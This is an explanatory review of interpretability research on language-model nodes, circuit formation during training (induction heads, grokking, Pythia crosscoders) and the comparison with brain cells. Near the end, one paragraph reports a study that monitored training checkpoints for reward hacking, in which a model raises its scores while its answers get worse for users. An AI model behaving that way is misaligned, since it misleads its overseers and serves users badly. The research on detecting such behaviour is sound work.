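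Weak activations have little effect on the average loss, but they may affect a particular answer. The 2.9 percent rise in loss also corresponds to a lot of training, because loss falls slowly late in training. At the rate Mircea and colleagues measured for OLMo 7B, the rise is equivalent to stopping after about 58 percent of the training steps. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but the setback is much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for an inserted autoencoder.

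Random text makes the detection test fairly easy. A description such as "Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from most other writing, but it might not separate them from passages about Utah. Accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how well a description would perform in ordinary use. Suppose a node is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and a detector is wrong 5 percent of the time on both active and inactive passages. The detector would flag about 51 passages per 1,000, and the node would be strongly active in only about one of them.

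Tigges and colleagues accept that some nodes are polysemantic, such as a Colorado node with a rare mode for "tornado". Shone and Dunlap looked at nodes' outputs instead, using the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A node added two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This is good evidence that individual contributions are readable, but a node that adds different concepts in different contexts would also pass the test.

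Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire is also arguing against its own earlier approach, because it previously built tools on sparse autoencoders, which its *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes. The studies by Anthropic fellows make the general case for nodes more credible, but they do not reproduce the 90 percent figure.

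### How many nodes a prediction needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. For each one, the researchers behind that name measured how many nodes the model had to keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which use every node on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their nodes but a larger number:

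| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Nodes needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the total number of nodes grew 36-fold. Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when all its active nodes are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 nodes in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8 percent, but they left a shared, always-on expert untouched. Including that expert, they kept about 18 percent of the model's active nodes. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active nodes together, 12 percent were enough.

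The routing network may account for some of this selectivity. It sends each expert only certain tokens, so a node there can look selective because it never receives most of the others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the nodes looked almost as selective. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

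These results weaken the claim that sparsity makes a large model easy to understand, but they don't show that its individual nodes are impossible to understand. A prediction could depend on 286,000 nodes that each have a simple role. Explaining that prediction in full would be a very large task. It therefore matters whether a few nodes are enough to explain particular behaviours.

For some grammatical choices, they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". They selected a set of nodes, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

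faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with every node fixed) / (full model's score − score with every node fixed)

A value of 1 means that the selected nodes reproduce the full preference. About 200 nodes came close to 1, so the circuit was as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used a layer's output, where the output weights have mixed the nodes. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. However, the sentences followed four simple templates, so this is a favourable case.

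Shilov, Fel and colleagues, mostly from Goodfire, searched more broadly in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). They found groups of nodes that were repeatedly important together across 10 million prompts, then tested the groups on new prompts. One group of six nodes in six layers makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six nodes, it was "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

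The researchers also did the reverse. They kept the six nodes and four others that are active on most text, and silenced the rest of the 86,016 nodes in those six layers. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", this changed the probability of the model's first choice by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.42 when they removed the six nodes. Removing any one of the six alone did almost no damage, so an experiment like Jonas and Kording's, which removed one transistor at a time, would have missed the group.

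Other groups handle plurals, closing brackets, addition and multiplication. But groups of up to 128 nodes explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on only 3.3 percent. The search may have missed groups that would explain some of the remaining prompts, and others may involve computations that no small group of nodes performs.

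The choice of texts could also make nodes look more orderly than they are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire for tests on gibberish, prompts designed to bypass safety rules, and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A description based on ordinary web text may not hold for such inputs, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

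### Features that match no single node

Many features found by transcoders are individual nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature's input and output directions with those of single nodes in 13 open transcoders. In the later layers of most models, features that closely matched one node accounted for about half of all feature activations. These were also the features that tended to reappear in a second training run. In early layers, few features matched a node.

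Single nodes were poor detectors of specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the node that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase was present where each was most active. It was present for 75.6 percent of the features but almost none of the nodes. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more nodes, the figure for nodes was 20.1 percent. So a model can hold information that is easy to find as a direction across several nodes but hard to find in any one of them.

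Whether single nodes are the better unit to use in practice depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that nodes generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a node's output direction to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

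Superposition may be common in the residual stream even if it is rare among nodes. The 1.7 million nodes of K2-Horizon 32B all add their outputs to a stream with 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression is needed much more in the stream than in the nodes, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the evidence that many nodes have readable roles.

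Overlap in the stream would still make it hard to tell how nodes affect one another. The direct connection between an earlier node and a later one is the dot product of the first node's output weights with the second's input weights. Because so many directions share so few dimensions, some of these products will be large by accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, two components may have a strong connection but never be active on the same text. Even a researcher who knew exactly what every node responds to would therefore have to run the model to find out which connections matter.

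## How do nodes and circuits acquire their roles during training?

A finished model doesn't show how its parts came to do what they do, so researchers compare checkpoints from the same training run. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same public collection of text. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, about 2.1 million per step. Its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The close spacing at the start is useful because a lot changes in the first 1 percent of training. The open OLMo models let researchers follow longer runs. One with about 1 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia.

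### Common words first, longer phrases later

Language models begin with statistics that a person could collect by counting. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and colleagues compared small transformers with n-gram models, which predict words from counts alone. A one-word model only knows how common each word is. A two-word model counts what followed the current word:

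probability of "iguana" after "that" = count of "that iguana" / count of "that"

The transformers' predictions were most similar to those of the one-word model at around step 1,000. They then came closest to the two-, three-, four- and five-word models, in that order.

The error signal suggests why models learn how common each token is before they learn which tokens follow which. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of a text, and an untrained model gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. The average error on the score for "the" is 1/50,000 − 0.05, or about −0.05, and the model can correct it without using the context. The signal that "Obama" follows "Barack" arrives only when the current token is "Barack", which may be at one position in a million. Linear networks learn strong components before weak ones for a similar reason.

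*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that word frequency is the main predictor of when a model learns a word. Children differ from models in that a word's concreteness and length also affect when they learn it.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked how much of the early progress such counts could explain. They compared the predictions *P* of two Pythia models with the real frequencies *Q* in 10 million tokens of text:

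gap = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q)

The gap is zero when the two match. It quickly fell to a low value for both one-word and two-word frequencies. During this period, the training loss approached the lowest value a predictor could reach from those frequencies alone. A model can therefore improve very fast at first while learning little more than which words are common and which words follow which.

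### One dictionary for many checkpoints

To see what forms after that, researchers need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Separate sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for this, since each produces its own dictionary. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary shared by several checkpoints. It takes in the activations *x* that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and computes a single list of feature activations *f*. Each feature then has a separate direction *d* for each checkpoint *c*:

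f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x at checkpoint c ≈ f₁ × (d₁ at c) + f₂ × (d₂ at c) + … + constants

loss = sum over checkpoints of [squared error + λ(f₁ × length of d₁ at c + f₂ × length of d₂ at c + …)]

The crosscoder learns the matrices *E* and the constants. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows how strongly the feature is present there. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on the word "teachers". If its direction has length 0 at step 512 and 1.5 at step 10,000, it adds nothing to the earlier reconstruction and a vector of length 3 to the later one. At a checkpoint where the feature doesn't exist, any length above zero would make the reconstruction worse and add to the penalty, so training the crosscoder shrinks the length towards zero.

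Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. They found two main groups of features. The first existed in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, though they reached full strength at very different times. Some appeared abruptly and others grew gradually.

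Once formed, features usually lasted. Most were present at more than 60 percent of the 32 chosen checkpoints. That is nearly the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the checkpoints come before that step.

Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They kept rotating afterwards, but much more slowly. A researcher who found a feature at step 500 and looked for the same direction at step 5,000 could wrongly conclude that the feature had vanished.

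This problem affects *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025), which trained an autoencoder on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3 percent of the autoencoder's subject-matter features, such as economics or genetics, were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share later rose in jumps, fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. The model may have reorganised its knowledge during the dip, or the features may have rotated to directions the autoencoder doesn't detect and then back. This method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

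Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase, in which the model learns word counts, and a feature-learning phase, which begins around step 1,000. They also measured how much room the features take up. For a feature with direction *d*, the share of a dimension it has to itself is

|d|² / sum over all features of (its dot product with d / |d|)²

For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 each. The total is 2, so they use the whole plane. If all three pointed the same way, the total would be 1. In both Pythia models, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues think the features from the random starting weights are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

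Song and colleagues and He and colleagues both measured early changes in Pythia, in roughly the same period of training. Their agreement makes it more credible that an important transition happens early, but the Pythia models share a design and training recipe, so the exact timing may be specific to them. Crosscoders, like sparse autoencoders, also find features in random weights, so finding a feature at a checkpoint doesn't prove that training created it.

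### From word endings to grammar

Features that form later tend to be more complex. Ge and colleagues had an AI model rate 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex) and found a correlation of 0.31 between a feature's complexity and the time when it was strongest, so complexity accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in timing. The order is clearer for particular types of feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

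To find out which features the model uses, Ge and colleagues gave it pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk". They estimated each feature's effect on the choice between "are" and "is" as

change in the feature's activation × slope of the model's preference

If the activation drops from 2 to 0 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8. The researchers then ablated the highest-ranked features at each checkpoint. Removing a few tens of features destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while keeping only a few tens preserved it. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these phrase features were each the most important at different points in training, while the model kept performing the same task.

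Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar shift in versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM with about 1 billion weights. They chose checkpoints at which grammatical accuracy or the pattern of activations changed markedly. Pythia's accuracy rose from chance to more than 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It improved on irregular plurals before it improved on sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

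For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the effects at all three:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
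| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relies more on particular words and word endings early in training, and more on grammatical categories later. The last two features gained most of their importance after accuracy had levelled off, so a model can change how it gets its answers while its test score stays steady. In BLOOM, shared features replaced some of those specific to individual languages, particularly for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

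Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which is much faster than ablating every feature but less reliable. They also labelled the features by hand, and the labels for early features are the least certain because many of those features have no obvious theme.

### How an induction head forms

Some roles belong to a pair of attention heads rather than to a direction in one layer. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues the pattern "A B … A" with "B". If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. Treating each word as one token, it works like this:

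1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at "Dursley" now also records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs". This query matches keys that record "the previous token was Mrs", so the head gives most of its attention to "Dursley".
3. The head copies information about "Dursley" to the current position, and this raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

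Induction heads work on any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identified them by testing models on repeated random sequences.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In all those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as

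loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token a probability about 1.5 times as high as the correct 50th token. The change made a small bump in the overall loss curve. The models also got worse at some predictions. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", they now wrongly predicted "Dursley".

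A one-layer model never develops ordinary induction heads, because their keys must carry information moved by a head in an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token directly, one-layer models learned to perform induction and deeper models learned it earlier. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had no ablations and as few as 15 checkpoints, so they called that evidence correlational.

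The two-step design may help explain why induction heads form abruptly. The previous-token head's output is useless for this purpose until a later head reads it, and the later head can't do its part without that output. As with the two weights in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, each part gets only a weak error signal while the other is weak. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully established this connection in realistic transformers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that data with longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads.

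Ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) suggest that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, rather than the induction heads that earlier work linked to it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of a task. Given "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", for example, they would represent "give the opposite" instead of copying an earlier word. They sit slightly deeper in the model than induction heads, and few heads belong to both groups.

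Researchers disagree partly because they use one name for two abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text helps with prediction in general, while the later work studied how models pick up tasks from a few examples. Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, so an induction head could be an early stage of a more general mechanism.

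Models can also lose the ability to use examples in the prompt. In experiments on artificial data, some models first learned to use these examples and later switched to answers stored in their weights, while their loss was still falling. A model's overall score can change suddenly even if no single head does. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, many heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp jump.

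Estimates of when a mechanism forms also depend on what researchers measure. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared mostly between 20 and 200 billion tokens, much later than the induction heads Olsson and colleagues studied. A head that copies any repeated token could form before separate features for particular kinds of repetition.

### Grokking: a smooth change behind a sudden one

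Researchers have seen hidden gradual change most clearly in a network that learned only one kind of sum. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

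The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle, so adding two numbers means adding two rotations. The score for a possible answer *c* is roughly a sum of cosines:

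score = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The network they studied most closely used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. If the five cosines count equally, the correct answer in the example, 37, gets a score of 5. For 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

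Most nodes in this network had readable roles, with a single value of *k* accounting for most of the activity of 433 of the 512. Ablations confirmed the explanation. Removing the five waves left the network doing no better than guessing, and removing all the other waves slightly improved its performance.

Knowing the finished solution, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was already there. They kept only the five waves in the network's output to see how well the rotation method worked alone. They also removed only those waves, to see how well the network did on its training pairs without them. These two measures, together with the size of the weights, divide training into three phases:

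- **Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400):** The network learns the training pairs without using the five waves.
- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400):** The rotation circuit gradually takes over on the training pairs, but test performance hardly changes.
- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000):** Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and test performance suddenly improves.

Weight decay favours the rotation circuit because that circuit handles every pair with smaller weights than memorising needs. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised on this task. With enough training data, their accuracy on the training and test pairs improved at the same time.

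Some sudden gains come only from how researchers score an ability. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. If a model's accuracy per token rises from 70 to 95 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 3 to 60 percent. Scoring alone does not explain grokking, because the loss on the test pairs also drops suddenly. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps in language models.

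Nanda and colleagues' measures are seriously limited as a warning system because they required a detailed understanding of the finished circuit. The researchers also couldn't predict when the jump would come. Even on this simple task, networks can learn different solutions. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two known algorithms, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", and calls the training process that produces them an open problem.

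It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models. They train on far more data, usually with fewer passes over it, and Barez and colleagues write that nobody has shown the numerical results to transfer. There are looser parallels in how language models learn facts. In one experiment, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and rapid improvement followed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes work on models that learn new facts in further training. A rough, unstable circuit forms quickly, then its layout settles and training refines the computations within it.

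### The same algorithm with different parts

A circuit can keep doing the same job while its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through all 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task.

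One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The finished circuit in Pythia-160M reaches "Mary" in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, just before or as the models learned the task. Larger models did not learn simple tasks sooner than medium-sized ones. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this is because all the models were trained on the same text, so any given pattern appeared equally often in each model's training.

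Individual heads gained and lost roles after that. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another specialised in continuing sequences, as in "Thursday, Friday", but lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured the importance of each step as

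effect of silencing the chosen heads / effect of silencing every head that could affect the same step

The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the final answer. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The algorithm was also similar in models of different sizes, though larger models used more components and kept them more consistently. These results are encouraging for people who study small models, but they cover only simple tasks in one model family. At a share of 50 percent, other mechanisms could also change considerably without being noticed.

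Ablating a component at several checkpoints shows when it matters. Trott and a colleague studied how models tell the animal in "friendly lamb" from the meat in "marinated lamb". In Pythia-14M, certain heads began to attend to the informative word as the model began to separate the two meanings. Removing those heads made no difference before that point but reduced performance after it. In larger models, removing one head did less damage because other heads had similar functions.

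An ablation result therefore applies only to the checkpoint where it was measured. Removing the name-mover head in Pythia-160M could damage the circuit at 20 billion tokens and have little effect at 40 billion, and both results would be correct. Tigges and colleagues treated whole heads and feed-forward layers as circuit parts, so they didn't measure how often single nodes change roles. But researchers can't assume that a node's role lasts unless they check it at other checkpoints. Cammarata's account, in which a node's roles develop from one another, depends on following the same nodes through training, which neither crosscoder study did.

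### Other random seeds, and leftovers

A node's number means even less in a different training run. A feed-forward layer adds up its nodes' contributions, so swapping two nodes along with all their weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models start from different random numbers, there is no reason for node 500 in one to correspond to node 500 in the other. Researchers have to match nodes by what they do, and some nodes may have no counterpart.

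The models' predictions are easier to compare. Trott describes a 2025 study in which Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models that saw the same data in the same order but started from different random weights. At first, each model gave every token nearly the same probability. The models' predictions then quickly became alike, diverged, and slowly grew more alike again. This last stage was weaker or slower in small models. Trott suggests that the models first agree because they all learn simple word counts, and then diverge because they generalise in slightly different ways. He found similar patterns in how models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him".

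Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally appear at similar stages in runs with different seeds, although some runs differ substantially. This fits the results on circuits, where training constrains what a model learns, and roughly when, more tightly than which components implement it. But similar predictions are only indirect evidence of similar mechanisms, since models can learn either of two algorithms for modular addition.

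A node can also keep a recognisable response after it stops being important. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) examined image classifiers, in which some nodes respond mainly to one class of picture. In the early and middle layers, this selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Ablating selective nodes did much more harm early on than later. The paper describes the selective nodes in the finished network as a vestige of early training, when they helped the network learn.

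This may help explain why the classifiers Saphra described improved when researchers prevented such nodes from forming. The nodes that are easiest to label in a finished network may not be the ones it relies on most. Language models may not contain the same kind of leftovers, but the early Pythia features that lose their importance are a good reason to look for them.

### Larger models and later training

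Nearly all of these results come from small open models. The largest model in the crosscoder studies has 6.9 billion weights, and Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, 1.4 percent of the 21.9 trillion used for K2-Horizon 32B. If induction heads also form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in K2-Horizon 32B, they appear within its first 251 steps, or 0.02 percent of training. But K2-Horizon 32B processes 2.5 billion tokens in about 126 steps, while Pythia takes about 1,200. It isn't clear whether the timing depends more on the number of tokens or the number of weight updates.

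The published K2-Horizon checkpoints may be too far apart to settle this. If the roughly 63 checkpoints per model were evenly spaced over the whole run, they would be about 17,000 steps apart, and the entire early transition would fall between the first two. They are better suited to studying the long period after the transition, when OLMo's activations kept changing even though its accuracy on grammar had levelled off.

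Researchers know even less about reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Tigges and colleagues did not study this stage. Others have used crosscoders to compare pretrained models with their chat versions, but comparing only these two endpoints doesn't show the order in which the changes occurred.

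Barez and colleagues describe a study that followed successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning from human feedback to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores while its answers get worse for users. Measurements such as the variety of the model's answers and how far it had drifted from its starting point gave some warning. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, a predictor based on these measurements would rank the first as riskier 82 percent of the time. The measurements describe the model as a whole, so they can't show which nodes or circuits had changed.

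## How far is a node like a brain cell?

Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what single brain cells respond to, and researchers who study nodes have borrowed many of their methods, including ablation. Neuroscientists' findings about cells apply to nodes only where the two work alike.

### Where the analogy came from

The first artificial neurons were a theory of the brain. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated each brain cell as a logical switch that either fires or stays silent. In their model, a cell fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, or "or" if its threshold is one.

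The model places every input on the cell body, so it has no dendrites (the branching fibres that receive most of a cell's inputs). It also does not learn, because its connections never change. McCulloch and Pitts argued that a network with fixed connections could be equivalent to one that learns, but they did not consider this equivalence "a factual explanation".

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) made the strengths adjustable. His units add up excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fire if the total reaches a threshold. Once a unit has been active, its impulses usually have more effect. He wanted to illustrate general properties of intelligent systems without getting caught up in "the special, and frequently unknown, conditions" of particular organisms.

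A modern node still has many inputs, adjustable strengths and a nonlinear output. Its output is no longer all-or-nothing, and it has a separate weight for each input, whereas Rosenblatt gave each sending unit a single strength that applied to every impulse it sent.

### From synapse to spike

A brain cell receives signals at synapses, the junctions where other cells contact it. When a signal arrives, the sending cell releases a chemical that binds to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors let charged particles through, which changes the voltage nearby. Excitatory synapses push the voltage up, and inhibitory ones hold it down. These changes fade as they spread along the dendrites towards the cell body. If the voltage at the start of the axon (the cell's output fibre) crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels to synapses on thousands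 of other cells.

The simplest model of this process adds up inputs that fade with time:

voltage above rest = sum over inputs of w × e^(−time since the input / τ)

Suppose each input adds 5 millivolts and τ is 20 milliseconds. Two inputs at the same moment raise the voltage by 10 millivolts, but two inputs 20 milliseconds apart raise it to only 6.8. If the threshold is 8 millivolts, the cell fires only in the first case. A node receives all its numbers at once and keeps nothing from one token to the next, so its output can't depend on timing in this way.

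Real dendrites do more than add up their inputs. One type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, passes little current unless the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours are active, and a group of neighbouring synapses can set off a local "NMDA spike" in their branch. According to *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, a review of dendritic signalling, dendrites do much of a cell's processing before any signal reaches the place where the main spike starts. That spike also travels back into the dendrites. Neuroscientists call this a backpropagating action potential, but it is a voltage pulse, not the chain-rule calculation used to train language models.

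Nodes and brain cells differ in several other ways:

| | Node in a language model | Brain cell in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One number per token, sometimes negative | Spikes of nearly equal size, whose timing and rate vary |
| Effect on others | A mixture of positive and negative output weights | Usually excites all its targets or inhibits all of them |
| Variety | The same formula for every node in the model | Many types, with different shapes, receptors and speeds |
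| Chemical modulation | None | Substances such as dopamine change how many cells respond at once |
| Loops | None within a forward pass | Many, within and between regions |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem. An activation can represent a cell's average firing rate if the exact timing of the spikes doesn't matter. A brain cell can excite some targets directly and inhibit others through an inhibitory cell, so its effects, like a node's, can have both signs. A language model also has a loop of sorts, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Chemical modulation is harder to match. The same stream vector always produces the same activation, whereas a brain cell may respond differently to the same input when the animal is alert than when it is drowsy.

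Energy use differs too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single data-centre chip can draw several hundred. These figures don't show which uses less energy per sentence, because one chip can serve many people at once. But a brain cell saves energy when it sends no spikes, while standard hardware usually performs a node's multiplications even when the node's activation is close to zero.

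### How many nodes make one brain cell?

People often say that one brain cell is worth 1,000 artificial ones. The number comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained networks to imitate simulated cells. They mainly used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of excitatory cell, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The networks had to use recent input spikes to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in a given millisecond.

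| Simulated target | Network that imitated it well |
|---|---|
| A simple cell that adds up fading inputs | 1 node |
| One dendritic branch with nine synapses | 1 layer of 4 nodes |
| The layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 nodes |
| The complete layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 nodes |

These counts leave out the output units. The network needed most of its depth to model the NMDA receptors, since one layer was enough once the researchers removed them. The version published a year later, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers for the complete cell.

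A network with seven layers of 128 nodes has 896 nodes, and Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reported that most of the successful networks had about 1,000. London warned in the article that this does not make a brain cell 1,000 times as complex as a node. The article also described the networks as 99 percent accurate. That figure is a score of 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of milliseconds with a spike above those without, not the share of milliseconds predicted correctly. For a cell that fires twice a second, a program that always predicted silence would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

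The number of nodes needed to imitate a brain cell depends heavily on the type of network. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that their seven-layer network had 9.2 million adjustable numbers and that performance had almost levelled off at four layers.

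*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) then matched the same simulated cell with a model that has about 8,000 adjustable numbers. The model has internal memories that fade at learned rates, and it adds up neighbouring synapses before combining them, much as a branch would. The earlier network had no fading memory, so it needed separate weights for different moments in the past. One gated node in K2-Horizon 32B has 15,360 weights, nearly twice as many as this model of a whole brain cell. Counting weights would therefore make a brain cell equal to about half a node, which is no more sensible than equating it with 1,000 nodes.

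The upper bound also applies only to the simulation, and real cells may be more complex. As the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine, the study compares one model with another, and nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real cell.

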